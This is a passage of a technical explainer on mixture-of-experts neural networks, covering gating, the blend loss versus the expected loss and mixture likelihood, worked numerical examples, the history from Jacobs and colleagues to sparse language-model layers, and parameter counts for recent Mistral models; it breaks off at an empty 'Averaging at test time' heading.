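# Mixture-of-experts models: how blended, competing and sampled experts learn

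## What a mixture of experts is

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model made up of several sub-networks, called experts, and a gate. Every expert can process the same input. For each input, the gate assigns every expert a number that determines how much it contributes to the model's output. Researchers developed the design around 1990 so that different parts of a model could learn different jobs. Many of the largest language models now use it, mainly to save computation, because such a model can store a very large number of learned values and use only a small share of them on any one input.

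### Networks and training

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input list might describe an image or a sound, and the output list might hold a probability for each possible label. Layers of simple units compute the output from the input. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The weights and a few similar constants are the network's parameters, and their values hold everything the network has learned.

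Training sets those values. Each training case pairs an input with a desired output, and a loss measures, as a single number, how far the actual output is from the desired one. A common choice is the squared error, which is the difference multiplied by itself. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, each of which shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It finds that direction from the derivative of the loss for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing these derivatives, applies the chain rule of calculus backward through the layers from the output and finds the derivatives for all the weights in one pass.

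A network with a single weight w can show the procedure. The network multiplies its input by w, the input is 2 and the desired output is 8. When w is 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 36. The derivative of the error with respect to w is −24, so the error falls as w rises. Raising w by 0.05 times 24, or 1.2, brings it to 2.2, which makes the output 4.4 and reduces the error to about 13. Further steps bring w close to 4, where the error is zero.

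### Interference between subtasks

Suppose the same network is also trained on a second kind of case, where the input is again 2 but the desired output is −4. Training on the first kind moves w towards 4, and training on the second moves it towards −2. If the two kinds alternate, w swings back and forth. If training averages over both, w settles at 1, the output is always 2, and every answer is wrong by 6. A larger network whose input distinguishes the two kinds could in principle get both right. But both kinds still change the same weights during training, so a correction for one can make the answers to the other worse.

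*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) presented a procedure for training systems of many separate networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases. Jacobs and colleagues wrote that training one multilayer network on different subtasks at different times generally produces "strong interference effects that lead to slow learning and poor generalization", where generalisation means performance on cases outside the training set. If the cases fall naturally into subtasks, a system can instead use several networks, called experts, and a gate that allocates each case to one or a few of them. When the output is wrong, only the weights of those experts and the gate change, so an expert that handles quite different cases keeps what it has learned. Jacobs and colleagues called the experts local because the weights of one are decoupled from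 those of the others, and because each expert often deals with only a small region of the possible inputs.

In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan simulated a retina on which one of nine objects appeared at one of nine places. The system sometimes had to identify the object and sometimes its place, so the same image called for two unrelated answers. There were three experts, one with 36 hidden units, one with 18 and one with none. In every simulation, one of the two larger experts learned to identify objects, while the expert without hidden units learned the places, an easier task that matched its simple structure. The gate's input was a signal naming the current task, so the system only had to learn which expert suited each task, not that there were two tasks.

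Jacobs and Jordan also trained a mixture to move a simulated two-joint robot arm along a set path with payloads of different mass. The gate received each payload's identity but not its mass. The six experts came to divide the payloads by weight category, such as light, medium and heavy, and the mixture learned significantly faster than a single network.

Early experiments directly support the first of the two complaints, slow learning. Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures and single networks of roughly equal size to tell four vowels apart. On average, a mixture of four experts reached the target error after 1,124 passes through the training data, while a single network with six hidden units needed 2,209. Both then classified 90% of the test cases correctly, so this experiment gave no sign that mixtures generalise better. Evidence for the second complaint, poor generalisation, came from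 a harder task with ten vowels. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, tested the systems on speakers whose voices were not in the training data. Given only the two main resonant frequencies of each vowel, the mixture misclassified 15.1% of the test cases and the single network 23.3%.

The single network's error was almost as high, 21.8%, when Nowlan and Hinton trained and scored it on the full set of recordings, so it had trouble fitting even the data it was trained on. Interference could explain this, but so could another kind of hard optimisation problem, and neither experiment measured interference itself. Nowlan and Hinton also did not match the systems for size. In one variant, the mixture started with almost 3,600 parameters and the single network with slightly more than 1,200. However, they had tried single networks of several sizes and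 kept the smallest that performed close to the best, so extra size alone probably does not explain the gap.

### The gate and its numbers

The gate is usually a small network of its own. For each input it computes one score per expert, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then turns the scores into gate weights. If xᵢ is the score of expert i, its gate weight is

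pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ)),

where n is the number of experts and exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give gate weights of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The gate weights are always positive and always sum to one, so they can serve either as proportions in a blend or as probabilities of choosing an expert. Only the differences between scores matter, and adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. With two experts, a lead of five points already gives the leader more than 99% of the weight. The formula is also smooth, meaning that a small change in a score makes a small change in every gate weight, and for that reason gradient descent can train the gate together with the experts.

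Equal scores produce equal gate weights. Nowlan and Hinton used this to avoid favouring any expert at the start of training. They set the weights in the gate's last layer to zero and gave the experts different random weights. The gate and the experts can also receive different inputs. In several of their vowel experiments, the experts received the sound frequencies and the gate received facts about the speaker.

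A designer can put the gate's numbers to use in four ways:

- Blend all the outputs: multiply each expert's output by its gate weight, add up the results and measure the error of the sum.
- Weight the separate errors: measure each expert's error on its own and average the errors with the gate weights.
- Sample one expert: draw an expert at random with the gate's probabilities and run only that one.
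- Blend the top k: run only the k experts with the highest scores, where k is a small number, and blend their outputs.

All four depend on gate weights that change with the input, which distinguishes the design from an ordinary ensemble. An ensemble averages the outputs of a group of networks in the same proportions for every input, so a network that performs badly on some class of inputs makes the result worse there. In a mixture, an expert that performs badly on a class of inputs does almost no harm if the gate gives it a weight near zero on them. In one of the vowel mixtures that Nowlan and Hinton trained, where the gate received the speaker's identity, one expert ended up with 84% of the men and another with 87% of the children, while the women were spread over several experts. With a fixed average, the expert for men would also have contributed to the output for every child's vowels.

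### History

Jacobs and Hinton first presented the idea at the Connectionist Summer School in Pittsburgh in 1988, according to a footnote in the 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues. In 1989 Hampshire and Waibel described the Meta-Pi network, a speech recogniser that blended the outputs of experts they had trained separately on subtasks known beforehand. The 1991 paper dealt with the case where the system has to learn how to divide the task, and it replaced the error of the blended output with error functions that make the experts compete.

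Hierarchical versions followed at once. In *Hierarchies of Adaptive Experts*, Jordan and Jacobs (1991) split the input space into regions, split those regions again, and learned a separate mapping inside each. In 1994 they trained hierarchical mixtures with expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating which expert accounts for each case and refitting the experts using those estimates.

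For about two decades, a mixture of experts was typically a complete model, with the gate at its output. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) moved the experts inside a deep network, with a separate gate at each mixture layer. That network saved no computation because it blended the outputs of all its experts. In January 2017, researchers at Google Brain published a sparse layer that runs only the few experts with the highest gate scores. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, appeared that June, and within days another paper combined it with the sparse layer.

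In 1991, the purpose of using separate experts was to improve learning. In a sparse layer, the main purpose is to reduce the computation needed to run a large model, and a layer can do this whether or not its experts do recognisably different jobs.

### Conditional computation

An ordinary, or dense, network uses every weight to process every input, so ten times as many weights require roughly ten times as many multiplications. With conditional computation, the model runs only some of its parts, and the input determines which. The model can therefore have more weights without a proportional increase in multiplications.

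If a layer has eight experts of one million weights each, and a gate picks two of them per input, the layer stores eight million expert weights but computes with only two million. With 56 more experts of the same size, it stores 64 million and still computes with two million. The gate has to compute more scores, but this takes little computation compared with running an expert. The machine still has to keep all the experts available, because the gate may pick any of them for the next input.

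A mixture of experts saves computation by skipping some of its experts. A softmax gate alone can't skip any, because its weights get small but never reach zero, so a model that blends all its experts has to run all of them. Of the methods listed above, only sampling and top-k gating can skip experts, and current language models generally use forms of top-k gating.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its experts are usually sub-networks within a layer. Each mixture layer has its own experts and its own gate, so the experts a token passes through at one layer can be unrelated to those at the next. Despite the name, such an expert is not a complete language model specializing in a subject such as medicine or law.

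Developers describe the size of these models by their total parameters, which are all the parameters the model stores, and their active parameters, which are those used to process a single token. For Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral describes as a mixture of experts, Mistral (2026) gives 1.05 trillion total and 52 billion active parameters, so the model uses about 5% of its parameters for each token. Mistral had given 49 billion active parameters for the preview version in October 2026. news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, a news report that draws on the company's model card, puts the number of experts at 128, of which four run at each step together with one shared expert. Those four are only about 3% of the 128 experts, but the active share of parameters is higher because the shared expert and parts of the network outside the experts run for every token.

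Models with the same number of experts can differ in size. Mistral also lists 128 experts with four active per token for its smaller Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters in total. For Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, Mistral (2025) gives 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters. Mistral Large 4 has about 56% more total parameters and about 27% more active parameters, so storage grew faster than computation between the two generations.

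## Blending outputs ties experts together

When a mixture blends the outputs of all its experts and is trained only on the error of the blend, the correction each expert receives depends on what the others produced. This dependence, called coupling, works against the original purpose of separate experts, because changing one expert changes the corrections to all the others.

### The blend loss and its derivatives

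For a single training case, let d be the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ its gate weight. The blend loss is

E = ‖d − Σⱼ pⱼoⱼ‖²,

where Σⱼ stands for a sum over all experts. The double bars and the exponent mean that the squared differences are added up over all the numbers in the output. For an output of one number, E is the ordinary squared error. This is the error that Jacobs and colleagues set out to replace in 1991.

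Raising oᵢ by a small amount raises the blend by pᵢ times that amount, so the chain rule gives

∂E/∂oᵢ = −2pᵢ(d − Σⱼ pⱼoⱼ).

The expression in brackets is the error of the blend, and it is the same for every expert. The expert's own error, d − oᵢ, does not appear. Two experts with equal gate weights therefore receive identical corrections to their outputs, even if one is almost right and the other is far off.

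A second differentiation gives the strength of the coupling. When each output is a single number, the derivative for expert i changes with the output of another expert j at the rate

∂²E/∂oᵢ∂oⱼ = 2pᵢpⱼ.

This cross term is 0.5 when both gate weights are 0.5, and about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. It is zero only if one of the weights is zero, and a softmax gate never produces a weight of exactly zero.

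The same loss can be rearranged to show what a single expert learns to do:

E = ‖(d − Σ pⱼoⱼ over all experts except i) − pᵢoᵢ‖².

The part in brackets is the residual, which is what remains of the desired output after subtracting the other experts' contributions. Expert i lowers the loss by making its contribution match that residual. If another expert changes, the residual changes too, and an output that was good for expert i may no longer be good. According to Jacobs and colleagues, this dependence couples the experts. They cooperate well, but training tends to reach solutions that use many experts for each case.

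### An example with two experts

Suppose the desired output is 10, two experts output 9 and 14, and each has a gate weight of 0.5. The blend is 11.5, so the squared-error loss is 2.25. The derivative of the loss with respect to each expert's output is −2 × 0.5 × (10 − 11.5) = 1.5, so gradient descent lowers both outputs. This moves the second expert closer to the target but moves the first, which was only 1 below it, further away. If the second expert stayed at 14, the first would have to output 6 to bring the blend to 10.

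In practice both experts' outputs would change. If gradient descent adjusted the outputs directly while the gate stayed fixed, the outputs would fall by equal amounts and stop at 7.5 and 12.5, where the blend is exactly 10. The second expert's error would shrink from 4 to 2.5, but the first expert's would grow from 1 to 2.5.

Hinton drew this situation in his lecture slides *Mixtures of Experts*, under the heading "A picture of why averaging is bad". The target lies between one predictor's output and the average of all the others, and Hinton asks whether we really want to move that predictor away from the target. In a later version, *Why it helps to combine models*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues gave the slide a more exact title, which states that averaging during training causes cooperation, not specialisation. The average in these slides weights every predictor equally, so the effect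 does not depend on a gate.

A gate adds a second way to reduce the loss. Suppose the outputs stay at 9 and 14 and only the gate learns. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the blend is 7.2 + 2.8 = 10 and the loss is zero. The first expert is much better than the second, but giving it all the weight would raise the loss to 1.

The derivative for the gate's scores leads to the same result. If y is the blended output and xᵢ the score of expert i, the softmax formula gives, for outputs of a single number,

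∂E/∂xᵢ = −2pᵢ(d − y)(oᵢ − y).

Gradient descent raises an expert's score if its output is on the same side of the blend as the target, even if the output is far past the target. Suppose the gate had nearly chosen one expert, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The blend would be 9.25, below the target of 10, so training would shift weight from the expert with an error of 1 to the expert with an error of 4. The shift would stop at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, when the blend reached the target.

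Outputs of 6 and 14 with equal weights also give a loss of zero. Each expert is wrong by 4, but the blend is exactly 10, so every derivative is zero and this case no longer changes the model. Outputs of −90 and 110 would give the same result.

### Why disagreement lowers the loss

A formula from Hinton and colleagues explains these cases. When predictors are averaged with equal shares, the mean of their squared errors equals the squared error of the average plus the spread, which is the mean squared distance of the predictors from their average. If the target is 10, outputs of 9 and 14 have a mean squared error of 8.5, with 2.25 from the error of the average and 6.25 from the spread. Outputs of 6 and 14 have a mean squared error of 16, all from the spread, because their average equals the target.

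The blend loss is therefore the average separate error minus the spread. Training can lower it by making the experts more accurate, or by making them disagree more in ways that cancel out. Disagreement is useful in an ordinary ensemble, where members train independently, because networks that make different mistakes partly correct each other when averaged. Training on the average can produce disagreement without this benefit, since one member's error may only offset another's. Hinton warned that the combination is much more powerful than predictors trained separately, so training it this way "can overfit badly", fitting the training cases much better than new ones.

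Later experiments with deep networks support this. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) examines why ensembles trained jointly on their combined output generally do worse than ensembles whose members train independently, even though the combined output is what matters in use. The paper attributes this to "learner collusion", in which members inflate their apparent diversity without being truly diverse. In experiments that isolated this effect, it severely damaged performance on new cases. The paper also reports that a first attempt to let the members cooperate without this side effect failed.

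This is good evidence that the cancelling in the example can happen in practice and do harm. It is weaker evidence about mixtures, because an ensemble has no gate to reduce a member's share on inputs that member handles badly.

### What the argument assumes

The derivatives hold for any model trained on the blend loss. The further claim, that such training leaves the experts without separate jobs, depends on four premises:

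1. The loss depends on the experts' outputs only through the blend.
2. Several gate weights stay well above zero on the same input.
3. The experts are flexible enough to take up the residuals that the others leave.
4. Nothing else fixes which expert does what.

If the training objective is only a loss on the blended output, the experts' separate outputs can vary without changing the loss, as long as their blend stays the same. With two equally weighted experts, for example, the first output can rise by any amount if the second falls by the same amount. An extra loss term can remove this freedom if it depends on the separate outputs or on the gate weights.

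It is less certain that several weights stay large, because the gate also learns. It might learn to choose one expert for each input, which would make the cross term negligible. The blend loss allows this, since if one expert outputs exactly the target of 10, a gate that gives it all the weight has a loss of zero. The loss can even push the gate towards one expert. If the outputs are 11 and 14, every blend is too high, so the gate minimizes the loss by giving all the weight to the expert that outputs 11.

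But the experts are learning at the same time. Both outputs fall, and once the first drops below 10 while the second is still above it, some blend of the two is exactly right, so the gate can remove the error without settling on one expert. Settling on one is therefore only one of many possible results, and the outcome depends on the starting values and on how fast the gate learns compared with the experts. If the gate does settle on one expert for an input, the coupling on that input becomes very weak. The objection therefore limits the argument, but it gives no reason to expect the gate to settle on one expert.

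The premise about flexibility requires only that the experts and the gate have enough flexibility between them, so a flexible gate can make up for simple experts. Suppose that each of two experts outputs the same number for every input, and that the desired output is 10 for one kind of input and 20 for another. Experts that output 10 and 20 solve the task if the gate picks the right one each time. Experts that output 0 and 30 also solve it, with gate weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the first kind of input and 1/3 and 2/3 on the second, even though neither expert's own output is ever correct. If training can't change the experts at all, the gate still learns to blend them, but no expert learns to fit another's residual.

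The last premise fails most often in practice. A designer can train the experts separately before combining them, give them different structures, or feed the gate a label that already divides the cases. Without such help, we have reason to expect the experts to share the work. If the gate weights were the same for every input, a mixture trained on the blend loss would be one wide network whose hidden units come in groups. The computer scientist John Bullinaria points out in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* that ordinary gradient descent tends to spread the processing over all the hidden units of such a network rather than form separate modules.

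Jacobs and colleagues did not test the blend loss, so the faster learning in their vowel experiments can't show what blending during training would have done. Two earlier systems that used a blend come closer to a test of this.

### Meta-Pi and the unused expert

Hampshire and Waibel, in *The Meta-Pi Network*, built a system to tell apart the sounds b, d and g in isolated Japanese words spoken by six professional announcers, two women and four men. They first trained a separate module on each announcer's speech, then trained a gate, which they called the superstructure, to blend the modules' outputs. The gate received the sound but no label identifying the speaker, and training adjusted it only according to how well the whole system recognised the sounds.

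The blend recognised 98.4% of the test sounds, about as many as a network trained and tested on a single speaker (98.5%). One network trained on all six speakers reached 95.9%. In *Connectionist Architectures for Multi-Speaker Phoneme Recognition*, Hampshire and Waibel compared Meta-Pi with several other designs on the same six speakers:

| Design | Connections | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all speakers | 6,233 | 95.9% |
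| Speaker networks merged into one, upper layers retrained | 37,400 | 96.3% |
| Sum of three networks trained with different error functions | 18,700 | 97.1% |
| Speaker modules, gate trained to identify the speaker | 144,000 | 98.3% |
| Speaker modules, gate trained on the final answer (Meta-Pi) | 144,000 | 98.4% |

Meta-Pi had about 23 times as many connections as the single network, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of separate experts. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both designs used speaker modules and were the same size, but differed in how the gate learned. Their results differ by 0.1 percentage points, or about four test sounds, so training the gate on the blended answer did not clearly help or hurt recognition.

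Meta-Pi is a poor test of coupling between experts because the modules had already learned their separate tasks when the blending began. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote. Meta-Pi can only show what a gate does when it learns from a blend of already competent experts.

The gate mostly combined the modules, singling out one in fewer than 30% of the utterances. Without being told to, it learned to group the speakers by sex, which it detected from broad features of the sound such as the energy at low frequencies. A typical male utterance then drew on several of the male modules at once. The gate sometimes picked a single speaker's module when the sound had features peculiar to that person. This supports both sides of the objection about the gate, because it can learn to choose one module under a blend but did not do so on most inputs.

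For Meta-Pi, Hampshire and Waibel trained a module on each of six speakers, but the trained gate never used the module for one of them, a man identified as MHT, on anyone's speech. It handled MHT's speech with a changing combination of the other male modules, and the system still recognised 99.8% of his sounds. Most utterances drew on several modules, so the other five did not each serve only their own speaker. Some accounts say that those five speakers each got their own expert and MHT had none, which is not quite accurate.

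Hampshire and Waibel attributed the result to how useful each module was across the whole data set. MHT's module worked well on his own speech, which made up one sixth of the training data, but badly on the rest. The other male modules could already cover his speech, so adding his own didn't improve the results. The gate was trained only to make the blended output correct, so nothing pushed it to match each speaker with the module trained on him. Hampshire and Waibel saw this as a strength, because a system that can reproduce one voice from models of other voices might adapt to new speakers without further training.

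### The "what" and "where" tasks

In Meta-Pi the experts were given their subtasks, but Jacobs, Jordan and Barto wanted a system that would discover the subtasks while its experts were still learning. They tried this on two tasks that Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn had designed in 1989, identifying an object and locating it on a simulated retina. As Bullinaria describes in *To Modularize or Not To Modularize?*, the retina is a grid of five by five cells, each on or off. Each of the nine objects is a pattern of five active cells within a three-by-three square, and the square can take nine positions on the grid, which makes 81 images.

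The system of Jacobs, Jordan and Barto compared the blend with the desired output, so its experts were coupled as the derivatives show. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the three researchers tried to counteract this by adding penalty terms to the loss that favoured solutions with only one active expert. Bullinaria reports that gated systems of this kind could learn to process the two tasks in separate experts, and that they appeared to learn faster, generalise better and suffer less interference.

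That success is not evidence against coupling, since the penalty was there to overcome it. A simple penalty of this general kind can be applied to the earlier example, with outputs fixed at 9 and 14, by adding c × p₁ × p₂ to the blend loss, where the designer sets the constant c. The penalty is zero if one expert has all the weight and largest if both have half. With c at 5, the total is lowest at weights of 0.875 and 0.125, which is still a blend. The lowest total gives the first expert all the weight only when c is at least 10. Above c = 40, giving all the weight to the worse expert also becomes a stable solution, and a gate that starts near it can get stuck there. This makes c awkward to set, because the right value depends on the size of the errors, which change throughout training. Jacobs and colleagues called redefining the error function itself a simpler remedy.

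Jacobs and Jordan had already adopted this remedy when they tested three experts of different sizes, so their result is not evidence of how the blend loss performs, even though both systems were given the same two tasks.

In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria objected to what experimenters might infer from such results. He argued that it is difficult to set up a gated mixture without an inherent bias towards modularity, meaning the use of separate units for separate tasks. A penalty on using several experts, for example, favours separation directly. So does Jacobs and Jordan's design, in which the gate received only the name of the task and the simplest expert suited only the easier task. Once Bullinaria removed the bias, he reported, the outcome depended on the error measure.

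To find out whether separation was an advantage in itself, Bullinaria left out the gate and simulated evolution in a population of ordinary networks. Each network had one layer of hidden units, and evolution determined how many of them could connect only to the "what" outputs, only to the "where" outputs, or to both. Networks that learned better had more offspring. With squared error as the loss, the shared units almost disappeared and the networks became modular. With cross-entropy, a loss based on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, nearly all the hidden units became shared. These networks also learned faster, typically mastering both tasks after about 16 to 32 passes through the data, compared with about 26 to 46 for the modular ones.

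The reason is that the two losses correct large mistakes differently. The networks' output units have an S-shaped response that is almost flat at both ends. With squared error, the correction is proportional to the slope of that curve, so a completely wrong output gets almost no correction. If learning one task pushes an output for the other task to the wrong end, the damage is hard to repair. Separate hidden units prevent this damage. With cross-entropy, the slope cancels out, so large mistakes get large corrections, and the extra flexibility of shared units outweighs the interference between tasks. When Bullinaria let the loss evolve between the two, it moved almost entirely to cross-entropy and the networks again became non-modular. This held for networks with as few as 9 and as many as 1,000 hidden units.

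Other conditions reversed the result. As Bullinaria reduced the proportion of possible connections allowed between layers, the number of shared units fell steadily, and it stayed near zero at half of full connectivity or less. He also tested pairs of classification tasks with continuously varying inputs. In one pair, full connectivity favored shared units; in another, every level of connectivity favored separate units. He concluded that the need for modularity in artificial systems depends on the problem.

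These networks had no gate and didn't blend experts, so they don't test the coupling argument. Bullinaria studied mixtures directly in *The Evolution of Gated Sub-Networks and Modularity in the Human Brain* and found that reliable conclusions about them were harder to draw than they first appear. His work does weaken the assumption that experts with separate jobs must make a better system. The blend loss does little to separate the experts, but whether that reduces accuracy depends on the task, the error measure and how many connections the network can have.

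## Making each expert answer alone

Jacobs and colleagues replaced the blend loss, which measures the error of the averaged output, with losses that compare each expert's own output with the desired one. They treated the gate as picking one expert at random for each case, using the gate weights as probabilities, rather than mixing the outputs. The chosen expert supplies the whole answer.

### The expected loss

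If the gate picks expert i with probability pᵢ, the average squared error over many such picks is

L = Σᵢ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖².

The expected loss is the average of the experts' squared errors, weighted by the gate. With a desired output of 10, expert outputs of 9 and 14, and equal gate weights, the squared errors are 1 and 16, so the expected loss is 8.5. The blend loss for the same outputs was 2.25.

The correction for each expert follows from the derivative

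∂L/∂oᵢ = −2pᵢ(d − oᵢ).

The bracket contains the expert's own error and nothing from the other experts. For the outputs 9 and 14 the derivatives are −1 and 4, so gradient descent raises the first output and lowers the second, and both move towards 10. The blend loss lowered both. Outputs of 6 and 14, which the blend loss left unchanged because their average was already right, now receive equal corrections in opposite directions. Differentiating again, with respect to another expert's output, gives

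∂²L/∂oᵢ∂oⱼ = 0 for i ≠ j,

so the direct coupling between experts is gone.

For the gate, raising the score xᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other weight pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying these rates by the experts' squared errors and adding up the results gives

∂L/∂xᵢ = pᵢ(‖d − oᵢ‖² − L).

Gradient descent therefore raises the score of an expert whose error is below the weighted average and lowers the score of one whose error is above it. In the example, the derivatives are −3.75 for the first expert and 3.75 for the second, so weight moves to the first. For given outputs, the expected loss is a weighted average of fixed errors, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the most accurate expert. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that brought the blend loss to zero give an expected loss of 4. Putting all the weight on the first expert reduces it to 1.

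Some coupling remains because the experts share a gate. Suppose the second expert improved from 14 to 10.5. Its squared error would drop to 0.25, and the average at equal weights would drop to 0.625. The first expert, with a squared error of 1, would now be worse than average and lose weight on this case, which would weaken its corrections. But the corrections could not change sign, as Jacobs and colleagues pointed out, because a gate weight is never negative. The first expert would still move from 9 towards 10.

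That guarantee covers one training case at a time. Over a whole training set, changing the gate weights can reverse the net direction in which an expert's output moves, and this is how experts come to divide the cases. For example, suppose an expert outputs 15 for every input, but the desired output is 10 for half the cases and 20 for the other half. If its gate weight is the same everywhere, the two corrections cancel and the output stays at 15. If the gate lowers the expert's weight on the cases where the desired output is 10, the upward corrections outweigh the downward ones and the output rises towards 20.

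### The spread between the experts

The expected loss and the blend loss differ by exactly the amount by which the experts disagree. The previous section used this relation for equal shares. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for any non-negative weights that sum to one. With y for the blended output, it reads

Σᵢ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖² = ‖d − y‖² + Σᵢ pᵢ‖oᵢ − y‖².

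The left side is the expected loss, the first term on the right is the blend loss, and the last term is the weighted spread of the outputs.

The proof starts by splitting each expert's error into two parts, d − oᵢ = (d − y) + (y − oᵢ). Squaring gives three terms: ‖d − y‖², ‖y − oᵢ‖² and twice the dot product of (d − y) and (y − oᵢ). Each term is then multiplied by pᵢ and summed over the experts. The first remains ‖d − y‖² because the weights sum to one, and the second becomes the spread. The third is zero because d − y is the same for every expert and the weighted sum of y − oᵢ is y − y.

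If two experts output 9 and 14 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their blend is 10, which matches the target. The blend loss is therefore 0, but the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4. The spread is also 4, so the identity holds as 4 = 0 + 4. All of the expected loss comes from disagreement between the experts, which the blend loss does not measure.

A mixture trained on the expected loss can reduce the spread by making the experts agree on an input or by concentrating the gate's weight on one of them. If every expert were flexible enough to give the right answer everywhere, all of them could learn the same function and the expected loss would be zero. The expected loss therefore stops rewarding errors that cancel, but it doesn't require the experts to do different jobs. For them to divide the work, something must make specializing useful, such as limited flexibility, and their starting values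 must differ so that one can begin to outperform another.

Disagreement helps when networks are trained separately and then combined. Krogh and Vedelsby were working on that case when they drew what at first looks like the opposite conclusion from the identity: "We want the networks to disagree!"

The spread does not contain d, so anyone can compute it without knowing the right answer. Since the blend loss is never negative, the weighted average of the separate errors is at least as large as the spread. Krogh and Vedelsby used the spread to choose training cases for five networks that learned a square wave. For each new case, they drew 800 random inputs and took the one on which the networks disagreed most. These ensembles generalised significantly better than ensembles that learned from randomly chosen cases. A small spread does not prove that the errors are small, since experts can agree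 on a wrong answer.

### The mixture likelihood

The expected loss has a weakness early in training. When the gate weights are equal, it corrects the worst expert most strongly (4 against 1 in the example), even though the better expert is more promising for the case. Jacobs and colleagues reported that the expected loss works in practice but that another function performed better. They used that function in their simulations but gave no figures for the comparison.

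That function treats each expert's output as the centre of a probability distribution over possible answers. Expert i assigns the desired output a probability density Pᵢ(d), which is high if oᵢ is close to d. If the gate draws one expert and the answer then comes from that expert's distribution, the overall density of the desired output is

P(d) = Σᵢ pᵢPᵢ(d).

This is the mixture likelihood. With a Gaussian, or bell curve, of standard deviation 1 around each output, the loss for one case is

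F = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²),

apart from a constant. The minus sign turns a high likelihood into a low loss. The logarithm allows the losses of separate cases to be added, since the likelihood of a whole data set is the product of the likelihoods of its cases.

The key quantity in training is the responsibility of each expert,

rᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−½‖d − oⱼ‖²).

A gate weight is the probability of an expert before the desired output is known. The responsibility is that probability updated by Bayes' rule using the desired output. An expert has a high responsibility if its gate weight was high and its answer was close to the desired output. Like the gate weights, the responsibilities sum to one.

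Jacobs and Jordan gave the derivatives for both parts of the model. In the present notation, for a standard deviation of 1, they are

∂F/∂oᵢ = −rᵢ(d − oᵢ) and ∂F/∂xᵢ = pᵢ − rᵢ.

Each expert's output moves towards the desired output in proportion to that expert's responsibility, and each gate weight moves towards the corresponding responsibility. The gate therefore learns to predict, from the input alone, which expert will be right.

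In the running example with equal gate weights, the two exponentials are exp(−0.5), about 0.607, and exp(−8), about 0.0003. The responsibilities are therefore about 0.9994 and 0.0006. The first expert's correction has a strength of about 1, and the second expert's is 0.0006 × 4, or about 0.002. The better expert now learns several hundred times faster than the second, which is free to adapt to other cases.

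This reversal depends on the standard deviation of the Gaussians. Jacobs and colleagues stated it for the case where the gate weights are equal and every expert is more than one standard deviation from the target. If the standard deviation were 4 instead of 1, the responsibilities would be about 0.62 and 0.38, and the relative strengths of the corrections would be 0.62 and 1.5, so the worse expert would again learn faster. Nowlan and Hinton fixed the standard deviation at 0.25 for all their mixtures, while Jacobs and Jordan allowed a separate value for each expert.

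The likelihood does not remove the direct coupling entirely. An expert's responsibility depends on how well the others did, and for outputs of a single number the cross term is

∂²F/∂oᵢ∂oⱼ = rᵢrⱼ(d − oᵢ)(d − oⱼ).

The cross term is about −0.002 in the example, but it can be large. For outputs of 6 and 14 with equal weights, both responsibilities are 0.5 and the cross term is −4, compared with 0.5 under the blend loss. Even a large cross term can't push an expert's output away from the target, because another expert's output affects the correction only through rᵢ. Since rᵢ is always positive, it changes the strength of the correction but not its direction, which depends only on d − oᵢ. Under the blend loss, another expert's output can also change the direction.

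A mixture trained on the likelihood can represent two possible answers to one input, whereas training on the expected loss pulls the experts together. Suppose the same input has a desired output of 10 in half the cases and 20 in the other half, so the gate cannot select the right expert for each case. Two equally weighted experts that output 10 and 20 have an average expected loss of 50, which falls to 25 if both output 15. But the mixture likelihood is higher for the experts at 10 and 20. F averages about 0.7 for them and 12.5 for two experts at 15, because putting half the probability on exactly the right answer is far better than putting all of it five standard deviations away.

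### Soft weights without sampling

For outputs of 9 and 14, a target of 10 and equal gate weights, the three losses have these effects:

| Loss | Output 9 | Output 14 | Direct cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend loss | falls, strength 1.5 | falls, strength 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss | rises, strength 1 | falls, strength 4 | 0 |
| Mixture likelihood | rises, strength about 1 | falls, strength about 0.002 | about −0.002 |

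The gate produces the same soft weights in every row of the table. The expected loss and the mixture likelihood both use these weights, and both give each expert a correction based on its own error. This contradicts the common account that soft weights entangle experts and that sampling one expert decouples them. The random pick is only a way to interpret the formulas. The sum in L includes every possible pick, weighted by its probability, so a computer can run all the experts and calculate the loss exactly without sampling.

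A loss evaluates each expert separately if it measures error before averaging. The blend loss averages the experts' outputs first and then measures a single error. Once the outputs are averaged, no later step can recover which expert caused the error, so the correction can be divided only by gate weight. The expected loss instead measures each expert's error and then averages the errors. The mixture likelihood also evaluates each expert on its own, then averages the resulting probabilities.

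This remedy has two drawbacks. Every expert must run on every training case, so the exact losses save no computation. The losses also require a desired output to compare with each expert's output. The 1991 experts were at the end of the model, where the training data supply that desired output.

### Averaging at test time

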